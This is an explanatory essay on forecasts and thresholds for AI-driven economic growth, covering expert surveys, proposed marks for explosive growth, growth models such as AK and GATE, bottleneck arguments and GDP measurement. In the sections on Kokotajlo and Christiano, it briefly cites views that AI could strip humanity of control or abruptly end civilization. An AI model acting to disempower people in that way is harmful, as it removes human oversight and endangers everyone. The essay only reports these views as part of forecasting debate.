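Respondents estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult research problems. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical work. It condenses years of research into months or days, no freelance programmer can outperform it, and robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more.

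On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The respondents then forecast growth, both overall and under each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts of annual US GDP growth.

| Percent a year | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
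| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI specialists | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

For economists and AI specialists together, the median forecast in the rapid scenario is 4.0 percent by 2045–2049. Even the overall forecast of 2.5 percent is higher than most official and private forecasts, which cluster around 2 percent.

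The economists expected so little growth from such capable machines mainly because they thought the effects would be delayed. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity, and many respondents expected the same of AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, also lists other reasons, including aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of power, chips and data centers.

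The median forecasts are very uncertain. For 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1 percent and a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7 percent. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but the sample was small, and the economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for this lowered the economists' long-run forecast in the rapid scenario from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. The survey screen also displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept forecasts close to those rates.

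### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham concluded from his collection of forecasts that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They attributed about 80 percent of the total variation in the economists' GDP forecasts for 2030 to each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario. Another 16 percent came from disagreement among economists about growth within the same scenario, and only 0.3 percent came from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were.

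The method somewhat exaggerates the contrast. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so economists who expect different rates of progress within that range appear to disagree about economics. That probably matters little, since the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. A more serious problem is that two people who accept the rapid scenario can still imagine very different machines, as Karger and colleagues note. Also, few respondents held the extreme views found in parts of the AI industry. Cunningham may well be right about the gap between Acemoglu and the forecasters of explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues about the gaps among economists.

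A second survey supports their reading. In February 2026 another group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shorter version of the same questions. Its economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20 percent, twice that in the first survey, but they did not forecast faster growth. Their median forecast of growth to 2030 was again 2.5 percent overall, and for the rapid scenario it was 3.0 percent, compared with 3.3 percent in the first survey.

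By December 2026, AI systems already met some of the survey's descriptions for the end of 2030. They often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is roughly the standard in the slow scenario. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code to another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the AI. That is far more than five days of human work, although a single project can't show that AI handles almost all jobs of that length. In mathematics, an AI system had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, the kind of result that would be rare in the slow scenario. The rapid scenario requires much more, including new materials for storing energy, cancer cures and highly capable robots.

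### Why 4 percent growth would still fit

If the rapid scenario fully occurred, the median economist in the survey would expect GDP to grow 3.3 to 3.5 percent a year, with the middle half of forecasts ranging from about 3 to 4.5 percent. The United States has exceeded that median before, averaging 4.06 percent a year from 1951 to 1973. The last ten-year period with average growth above 3.5 percent was 1992–2001. Growth of up to about 4 percent therefore fits forecasts that treat AI as a large technology with historical precedents, even though it would be about twice the official projections.

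The productivity forecasts have less historical precedent than the GDP forecasts. Postwar GDP grew quickly partly because the workforce grew, but the economists expect rapid AI progress to reduce the share of adults in the labor force from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. In that scenario, their median forecast is that labor productivity will grow 3.2 percent a year in 2025–2029 and 4.0 percent in 2045–2049, while total factor productivity (TFP) will grow 2.0 percent and then 2.5 percent. The rates for this decade would roughly match the best US periods on record, and those for the 2040s would exceed them. Labor productivity growth of 4 percent a year would therefore be new for a frontier economy, even though economists had forecast it.

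## Which growth rates have been proposed as the mark of a break?

The proposed growth rates range from 1.8 percent a year to more than 30 percent. Two economists chose a rate to settle a bet, and several AI researchers chose one to define how powerful an AI system must be to count as "transformative". Hardly anyone chose a rate to identify when the old trend had ended. The rates also apply to different quantities, from US output per hour to gross world product.

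High growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. Output that grows at a rate *g* every year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2 percent, that is 0.693 ÷ 0.0198, or 35 years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time, years | Output after ten years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 4% | 18 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
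| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

### From 1.8 to 3 percent

The lowest mark comes from a bet between the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon. Brynjolfsson bet that productivity growth in US private nonfarm business "will average over 1.8 percent per year" from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026), by one of his co-authors, gives the wording. The stake is $400, but Brynjolfsson called the wager "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

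The bet is about whether productivity growth would recover from the slow 2010s. Gordon put growth in that decade at 1.1 percent a year, so the bet's threshold of 1.8 percent looked like a speed-up of more than 60 percent. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson 2026) puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 percent, which would make the speed-up only about 20 percent. Either way, 1.8 percent is below the postwar average of 2.2 percent, so Brynjolfsson could win without productivity growth rising above its old trend.

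Brynjolfsson is well placed to win the bet. Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, so growth of about 0.8 percent a year until late 2029 would be enough. He could win even if AI isn't the cause. The economist Daniel Rock, who also expects him to win, thinks any AI contribution so far probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, because generative AI is still too new to affect national figures.

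A return to growth of about 3 percent, the pace of 1995–2004, would be a more demanding mark. Syverson compares the recent rise in productivity growth, from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, with that boom. He calls the rise "hardly unprecedented", although it would leave GDP per person 7 percent higher than otherwise if it lasted a decade. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* reports that Goldman Sachs economists forecast in 2023 that generative AI would add just under 1.5 points a year for ten years after widespread adoption. Added to the pace of the 2010s, that also comes to about 3 percent. Growth at this rate would indicate a boom rather than a slump, but it would not show that AI had done more for growth than computers did in the 1990s.

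For output per person, 3 percent a year is a more defensible threshold. Ramani and Wang, in a collection of arguments against an early AI growth explosion, point out that trend growth in GDP per person in frontier economies has never exceeded that rate. Sustained growth above it would be new, but none of the better-known proposals uses 3 percent as its threshold.

### Around 10 percent

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people should not wait for world output to accelerate, because he claimed humanity could lose most of its ability to reduce the risks from AI before then. He explained in a comment that by acceleration he meant growth rising to a "noticeably higher" level, "say, to 9%+ per year", which would double world output every eight years. He drew a parallel with European conquest. By 1700 European powers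 controlled the oceans and most of the Americas, while world output was still on roughly its old path.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed 10 percent world growth because he wanted a test that AI companies could not pass just by announcing that they had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%," he said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Satya Nadella* (2025).

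Nadella's 10 percent benchmark is ambiguous. Moments before giving it, he also mentioned 7 percent, and 5 percent after inflation for the developed world. The 10 percent may include inflation, because he put the developed world's current growth at 2 percent before inflation and about zero after it. In fact, 2 percent is close to the rate after inflation. GeekWire's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has a formula to gauge the long-term success* (2025) reports that later in 2025 he applied the 10 percent to the developed world alone and said this "may have been the peak of the Industrial Revolution". British growth in that period was far below 10 percent, even on the early estimates that historians have since lowered.

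Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given several similar growth forecasts. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites his suggestion of 10 to 15 percent a year. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he said 10 to 20 percent was possible and ruled out 300 percent. At Davos in January 2026, he described growth of 5 to 10 percent alongside 10 percent unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. He gave no rule for deciding whether these forecasts had come true.

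Whether 10 percent annual GDP growth would mark a break depends on where it happened. A single country might reach that rate just by catching up with richer ones, as China very nearly did. The frontier economies and the world as a whole have never sustained anything close to it.

### From 20 to 30 percent

The most widely used definitions of explosive growth are based on growth about ten times as fast as today's. Frontier output per person grows by about 2 percent a year and world output by about 3 percent, so the threshold is 20 percent for output per person and 30 percent for world output. That is probably why researchers switch so freely between the two figures.

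Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, defined transformative AI as AI that drives gross world product to grow at about 20 to 30 percent a year. The grantmaker wanted to know when AI might have effects that large so it could weigh the risks against other causes. Kokotajlo quotes another version, in which the software would cause a tenfold acceleration if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Under that version, AI could already be transformative while regulation or slow adoption kept output growing at its usual pace, so growth statistics can test only the first version.

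Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) sets the mark at gross world product growing by more than 30 percent a year. Cotra had estimated an 80 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100, and Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss that estimate. He used total world output because he was forecasting it and because its long record provides the strongest argument for explosive growth.

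*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) has the most careful wording. It requires real gross world product in one year to exceed 130 percent of its maximum over all previous years. Output must be measured as statistical agencies measure it, under conditions at least as good as those in today's frontier economies, including proper treatment of new products. Even large improvements in people's lives from AI would therefore not count if GDP leaves them out.

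Even within this range, the choice of rate matters. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls 30 percent annual growth the "strict bar". In its growth model, output may grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of economically useful tasks, while 30 percent growth requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent of them.

### The odds in one debate

*The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI, defines explosive growth as at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, lasting for at least a decade. They debated how likely this would be if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do now. Besiroglu gave it a 65 percent chance. Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent, most of that for rates near the bottom of the range.

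Clancy pointed out that the definition is demanding, since ten years of growth at 20 percent would equal about 90 years at 2 percent. He doubted that models built to explain steady growth could be trusted so far outside past experience. Besiroglu answered that growth had accelerated before, with farming and with industry, so the possibility of another acceleration should be considered on its merits. They also disagreed about how long the tasks that still required humans would limit growth. By the end, Besiroglu had widened his estimate to a range of 25 to 75 percent, while Clancy had not changed his.

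These odds all assume that the AI exists. Besiroglu put the chance of such AI this century at about 80 percent, and multiplying that by his 65 percent gives 52 percent. In their paper, he and Erdil similarly put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Multiplying Clancy's estimate by the same 80 percent gives 8 to 16 percent. Clancy proposed that he and Besiroglu meet again once GDP per person had tripled, which would take 55 years at 2 percent growth and six years at 20 percent.

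### A test based on doublings

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that concerns the path of growth more than its speed. It distinguishes a slow "takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy in stages, from a sudden one. By his definition, which AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output has doubled over "a complete 4 year interval" before its first one-year doubling begins. For a slow takeoff, then, growth has to average 19 percent a year for four years before it reaches 100 percent in one. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling to precede a two-year doubling. An eight-year doubling means growth of about 9 percent a year, the same as Kokotajlo's mark.

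In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejected the premise that growth figures would give warning. In the scenario he considered most likely, growth stays at around 5 percent a year until AI abruptly ends human civilization, so the four-year doubling never happens.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises the less drastic objection that AI could improve gradually but remain such a small part of the economy that growth barely changes until AI is about to dominate it. A reply to that post responds with a calculation that assumes AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, but it has already doubled over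 the four years before that year.

If human output also grows by 2 percent a year, total output in this example grows by about 5, 9, 23 and 52 percent in those four years, and by 101 percent in the fifth. That counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, total output would first double within a year once AI was producing only about an eighth as much as people. Output would have grown by little more than a fifth over the preceding four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. The result of the test therefore depends heavily on how quickly the AI part of the economy grows, even if the technology improves smoothly.

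### Rebounds, countries and durations

Several of these definitions would count a recovery from a disaster as a break. Suppose a war cuts world output from 100 to 70 in one year and it recovers to 95 the next. Growth in the second year is 36 percent (95 ÷ 70 = 1.36), which passes a simple test of more than 30 percent annual growth, although the world is still poorer than before the war. The rebound fails Erdil and Besiroglu's test, which compares output with the earlier peak of 100 and so requires it to exceed 130.

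They chose the previous maximum for this reason, and it would only slightly delay the recognition of a real explosion. If output grew by 40 percent a year from the low of 70, it would reach 98 and then 137, and so pass the test one year late.

Rebounds have already produced misleading figures, such as the 33 percent annualized growth of US GDP in the third quarter of 2020. AI Impacts found a similar problem with world output, which declined in the two centuries before 1300 and then doubled in the next three.

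| Proposal | What must grow | Required growth | For how long | Could a rebound pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and Gordon | US output per hour | Over 1.8% a year | Ten-year average | Unlikely |
| Kokotajlo | World output | 9% a year or more | Not stated | Yes |
| Nadella | World or developed-country output | 10% a year | Not stated | Yes |
| Cotra | World output | 20–30% a year, driven by AI | Not stated | No, if the cause is known |
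| Clancy and Besiroglu | World output or output per person | Ten times the past century's rate | At least ten years | No |
| Davidson | World output | Over 30% a year | Not stated | Yes |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World output | Over 130% of the previous maximum | One year | No |
| Christiano | World output | Doubling in four years before doubling in one | Four years | Yes |

The previous-maximum rule does not protect a productivity threshold the way it protects a GDP threshold, because output per hour can jump during a slump. Syverson thinks the large rise and fall in US productivity during the pandemic was mostly spurious, a result of changes in who was working and how intensively firms used their equipment. Averaging productivity growth over many years is a better safeguard, and the Brynjolfsson-Gordon bet uses such an average.

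Whether growth counts as a break can depend on how long it must last. Erdil and Besiroglu's test requires only one year, so a single jump of 31 percent would pass even if growth then stopped. Ten years of growth at 25 percent would fail in every year, even though output would grow to more than nine times its starting level. Under Clancy and Besiroglu's definition, the single jump would not count. The ten years at 25 percent would count if the baseline is 2 percent growth in output per person, but not if it is 3 percent growth in world output.

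World output is also slow to reflect a boom that starts in one place. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30 percent a year and everyone else grew by 3 percent, world output would at first grow by just under 10 percent. That would meet Kokotajlo's mark but none of the explosive-growth tests. The choice between total output and output per person matters mainly at low rates, because population growth of 1 percent a year is a third of a 3 percent threshold but only a thirtieth of a 30 percent one.

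### Between 4 and 20 percent

Apart from Kokotajlo's passing remark and Nadella's shifting benchmark, few proposals fall between 4 and 20 percent. One reason is that the proposals come from two groups asking different questions. Economists forecasting ordinary growth rarely go above 4 or 5 percent. Davidson's "standard story", his term for forecasts in line with the past 150 years, includes a rise to about 4 percent. In a survey he cites, every expert was 90 percent sure that average growth in GDP per person to 2100 would be below 5 percent. AI researchers began with a tenfold acceleration, which implies growth of 20 percent or more.

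In some models, growth also passes through the middle range quickly. In a 2001 model by Robin Hanson, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe, output grows by 4.3 percent a year before machine intelligence spreads and on the order of 40 percent a year afterwards. In the example of AI output tripling every year, growth rises from 5 to 23 percent in two years. In such models, a marker at 10 percent would describe a brief transition.

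Other forecasts fall in the gap. Harford (2025) reports in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that the investment firm ARK Invest considers 7 percent real growth plausible. The research organization RAND used a simulation to compare a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can completely replace them. Full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to GDP growth, with a median of 2.6. Added to 2 percent growth, that would make about 5 or 6 percent.

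Growth of 7 percent a year would double a frontier economy's output every decade. No such economy has grown that fast for long, yet this rate would still not meet any test for explosive growth. Syverson gives one practical reason for a marker in this range. Past technologies raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 points for a decade or two, and displaced workers found other jobs without much strain on the wider economy. He thinks an extra 5 to 10 points a year, which has never appeared in economy-wide data, might displace workers faster than the economy can move them into new jobs.

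## Would highly capable AI have to produce explosive measured growth?

Forecasts of 20 or 30 percent growth come from ordinary growth theory with the added assumption that a machine can do a worker's job. Firms today can reinvest profits in more equipment, but they can't manufacture more workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. AI that could do any job would remove this limit. Measured growth would then depend on how much work still needed people, and on how statisticians add up products whose output grows at very different rates.

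### When machines can replace workers

If machines do all the work, including building more machines, then doubling the machines doubles output. Economists call this an AK model, after its equation:

*Y* = *A* × *K*

*Y* is yearly output, *K* is capital (including AI systems and robots), and *A* is what a dollar of capital produces in a year. If society reinvests a fraction *s* of its output, and a fraction *d* of its capital wears out each year, then:

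growth rate = *s* × *A* − *d*

US capital is worth very roughly two and a half years of output, so a dollar of capital produces about 40 cents a year. If society reinvests 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, growth is 3 percent (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05). Replacing workers is therefore not enough to produce explosive growth. For 30 percent growth at the same rates of reinvestment and wear, a dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 a year.

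Cheap AI workers could make capital that productive. In a model by Erdil and Besiroglu, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the computing power to do one person's work costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that the actual cost would be about the same, assuming that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain. If it were $60,000 instead, growth in their model would be only about 11 percent. These figures exclude the cost of robot bodies, which physical work would require.

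If AI also does research, *A* rises too. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that ten times as much research effort eventually makes productivity roughly double. Growth can still accelerate despite these steep diminishing returns, because more capital raises output, which funds more research, which raises the output of all the existing capital. If research effort grows in line with output and raises productivity immediately, output is proportional to *K*^1.47, so doubling capital raises output 2.8 times.

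The table shows a simple simulation of both cases. Each dollar of capital initially produces a dollar of output a year, society reinvests 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

| | AI does production only | AI also does research |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in year 1 | 15% | 23% |
| Growth in year 5 | 15% | 34% |
| Growth in year 10 | 15% | 71% |
| Output after ten years, as a multiple of the start | 4 | 28 |

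Research takes time to pay off, so a real acceleration would be slower than in the last column. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many models of this kind. Their outcomes range from a moderate speed-up to output that becomes infinite in finite time.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that AK models, which assume that doubling capital doubles output, are fragile. If output slightly less than doubles, growth eventually fades, and if it slightly more than doubles, growth accelerates toward infinity. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the assumption doesn't have to hold exactly once research is included. With Bloom's estimate of the returns to research, growth still explodes if the exponent on capital is above 0.68, well below the 1 in the simple AK model. The essay doubts that the estimate would hold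 for vast numbers of AI researchers, and expects the return on research to fall toward zero. That is possible, but returns would have to worsen faster than they have so far, because Bloom's estimate already includes the historical decline in research productivity, which has halved about every 13 years.

### GATE and the path to full automation

The AK model describes an economy that has already automated everything. To simulate the path there, Epoch AI built a model called the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes its three linked parts:

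- **AI development.** Spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- **Automation.** More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more "digital workers" for each one.
- **The economy.** People, digital workers and other capital produce output, and part of that output pays for more AI.

In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest so that people get the most value from their consumption over time. Tasks are complements, meaning the economy needs some of each, so the tasks AI cannot yet do limit how much the others can add to output.

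Even so, growth under the default settings can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Epoch AI then assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three obstacles in place, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive only around full automation. Epoch compares the 12 percent to the fastest growth East Asian economies reached in the 20th century.

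The dates in these simulations are much less credible than the general pattern. In the default run, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch considers extremely unlikely. Growth is that fast partly because the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Actual investors have committed far less, and even the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centers is a fiftieth of that. With the first two obstacles in place, the planner still invests 15 percent of world output. Epoch suggests that real investors may be spending too little, but acknowledges that GATE could omit something investors know about.

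GATE also treats physical and mental tasks alike, although robots have progressed more slowly than software, and it doesn't account for shortages of training data. Both simplifications make growth look too fast. But GATE leaves out any effect of AI on research outside computing, which makes growth look too slow. Growth in GATE comes entirely from the expanding supply of labor, as in the left column of the table above.

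### Weak links

Suppose that developing medicines takes two tasks, designing drugs and testing them on patients, and that an abundance of one is a poor substitute for the other. A simple formula for this is:

output = 2 ÷ (1/design + 1/testing)

With one unit each of design and testing, output is 1. If AI increases design tenfold, output rises only to 1.8, and even unlimited design would raise it only to 2. If design instead grows by 50 percent a year and testing by 1 percent, output grows by 21 percent in the first year, 7 percent in the fifth and 2 percent in the tenth. Growth slows even though design keeps improving at the same rate, because testing becomes almost the only limit on output.

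The elasticity of substitution measures how well tasks can replace one another, and in this formula it is 0.5. If it were zero, extra design would be worthless without extra testing. If it were 1 or more, unlimited design alone would give unlimited output. Every argument about bottlenecks therefore depends on an elasticity below 1.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a model that Erdil and Besiroglu summarize. Automation lets machines do more tasks, which raises capital's share of income, but it also makes those tasks cheaper, which lowers that share. The two effects can cancel out, so growth can remain steady even when automation is nearly complete. The same can happen in research, where growth depends on whichever steps are still hard to improve, a constraint that only full automation reliably removes.

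Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these slow steps "weak links". For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. In Conversable Economist's summary of the essay, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones notes that an ordinary desktop has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Jones still thinks AI may well speed up growth, but only after it has automated the vast majority of weak links.

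Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify the argument using an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 2 percent. Mental work that could be done remotely is perhaps a third of GDP. If AI did all of it at no cost, GDP would rise by 18 percent, which is less than it ordinarily grows in a decade.

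The 18 percent figure assumes that everything else stays the same, including the number of people doing other work. Many displaced workers would look for other jobs, however. If they all moved into the remaining two-thirds of the economy and were as productive as the people already there, GDP would rise by nearly 80 percent. But retraining would take years, and many would never match that productivity, so the true gain probably lies between the two figures.

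Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth over time, based on how automation has affected the US economy since 1950. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If people had handed no more tasks to machines after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) up to 2023 would not have happened.

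Their results for the future depend on how fast machines improve:

| | AI continues the pattern of US business | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement of machines relative to people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Explosive, but only after 75 years or more | Explosive before 2060 |
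| If some tasks always need people | Falls to about 0.5% | Falls to about 0.5% |

In the slow case of Jones and Tonetti's model, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. Growth still eventually approaches 19 percent a year, as the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it.

The historical estimates are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and date the automation of each, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage in US business could be as low as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6.

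### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that economists and AI developers disagree about growth largely because economists take weak links more seriously. But they also disagree about how quickly the weak links will disappear. In the fastest scenario in a version of Charles Jones's work, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. In response, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) expects at least 30 percent by then, arguing that AI will automate tasks sooner than Jones assumes.

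A formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows how much this matters. It gives the most research that people and AI could do together if computing power were unlimited and everyone moved to the tasks that AI couldn't do:

ceiling = number of people × (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1 ÷ (1 − elasticity))

The same formula gives the ceiling on the labor input in a model of the whole economy. The table shows how much the ceiling rises as automation spreads, using the elasticities from Jones and Tonetti and from GATE's default settings.

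| Share of tasks AI can do | Elasticity 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | Elasticity 0.61 (GATE) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 27 times | About 350 times |
| 99% | About 720 times | About 120,000 times |

Automating the first half of tasks raises the ceiling much less than automating the last tenth. This also explains GATE's early burst of growth. When AI can do 30 percent of tasks, the labor input can rise by at most 2.5 times. Five years of growth at 20 percent a year would reach that limit, and growth would then slow unless AI kept taking over new tasks.

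With an elasticity of 0.3, the share of tasks that need people would have to shrink by about 17 percent a year to sustain 30 percent growth, halving in less than four years. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the share initially shrinks by 1.7 percent a year in the slow case and 4 percent in the fast one. Explosive growth would require automation about ten times as fast as in the slow case.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) think AI research could provide that speed. In their model, progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, output heads to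 infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads fast enough.

The evidence is strongest for software research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. This assumes that no other bottleneck appears, but the paper identifies a serious one in the computing power researchers need for experiments to test new ideas. If that need grows in proportion to the size of AI models, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

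Faster AI research would not automatically shrink the share of work that needs people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates improvements that make AI cheaper to run from those that let it do new tasks. If AI only gets cheaper, output from the automated tasks rises sharply, then growth slows as human labor becomes the limit. Some of the remaining tasks may still need people for decades. Jones and Tonetti's examples include looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

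Permanent bottlenecks might not prevent a temporary explosion in growth, though. If people always had to do 5 percent of tasks, the ceiling on output would still rise about 72-fold, even with an elasticity of 0.3. That would allow 16 years of 30 percent annual growth. So the weak-link argument is good evidence against explosive growth while AI can do only part of the economy's work, but much weaker evidence once AI can do nearly all of it.

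### How GDP weights fast-growing products

Real GDP growth is approximately an average of the growth rates of all products, weighted by each product's share of spending. If a product accounts for 20 percent of spending, a 1 percent rise in its output adds 0.2 percent to real GDP. If a product's price falls so far that its share of spending shrinks, its output can grow enormously while adding less and less to measured growth.

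Suppose people initially spend 10 percent of their budgets on AI services. Their use of these services doubles every year, but the price falls by 60 percent, so their spending on them drops by a fifth. Output of everything else grows by 1 percent a year at constant prices. The third row of the table uses the US method, which averages the results of using each year's old and new prices.

| | First year | Eleventh year |
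|---|---|---|
| AI services' share of spending at the start of the year | 10% | 1.1% |
| Growth in AI services | 100% | 100% |
| Real GDP growth | 8.0% | 1.7% |
| Growth if statisticians kept the original prices | 10.9% | 99% |

By the start of the eleventh year, people use about a thousand times as many AI services as they did at first, yet GDP growth is below 2 percent. Calculating GDP at the original prices would put growth at nearly 100 percent, but it would also value the thousandth unit as highly as the first, and people's spending suggests that they value it less.

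The result depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. If the price fell by only 40 percent a year while use doubled, spending on AI services would rise by a fifth each year. AI's share of total spending would grow, and GDP growth would accelerate. The arithmetic resembles the weak-link argument, but here the limit is what people want to buy, so it could hold down measured growth even if machines could do every job.

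### Full automation and new products

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) shows that new products can hold down measured growth in the same way. In one example, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by only 1 percent a year. People are better off because they have as much food as before and music too. But as they get used to plentiful food, they spend a larger share of their budgets on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent toward 1 percent.

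Real GDP in this example also depends on the order of events. If the quartets later disappeared, people would have the same food they would have had anyway, but measured GDP would be lower than if the quartets had never existed. Economists can rule out such results only by assuming that everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget in the same proportions, however rich they become. But the poor spend a much larger share of their income on food than the rich do.

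Trammell also models an economy in which the output of every product eventually becomes unlimited while GDP growth never changes. By the time a product becomes free, people have moved their spending to newer, scarcer ones. He compares this to books, where anyone can open as many digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new titles.

This would hold back growth after full automation only if output of new products grew more slowly than output of old ones. Trammell gives two reasons it might. A wider range of products leaves fewer researchers to improve each one, and producers often learn by doing, which is slow while they make only small quantities. Neither guarantees slower growth, because output of many recent inventions, such as semiconductors, has grown faster than output of older products.

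He therefore considers the effect of full automation on measured growth ambiguous. His central guess is that if machines could do everything, including copying themselves, growth would eventually reach at least a million times today's rate. But he gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, will permanently hold growth to no more than ten times today's rate. Even without such a limit, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth will stay below that level. Together, these odds imply about a 50 percent chance (1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3) that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate, which is roughly the threshold for explosive growth.

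Trammell's examples show that GDP could fail to reflect a technological explosion, but not that it probably would. They matter most for interpreting low growth, because growth of 3 percent a year would not prove that AI hadn't transformed the economy. Growth of 30 percent would still be strong evidence that it had.

### Decisive effects before faster growth

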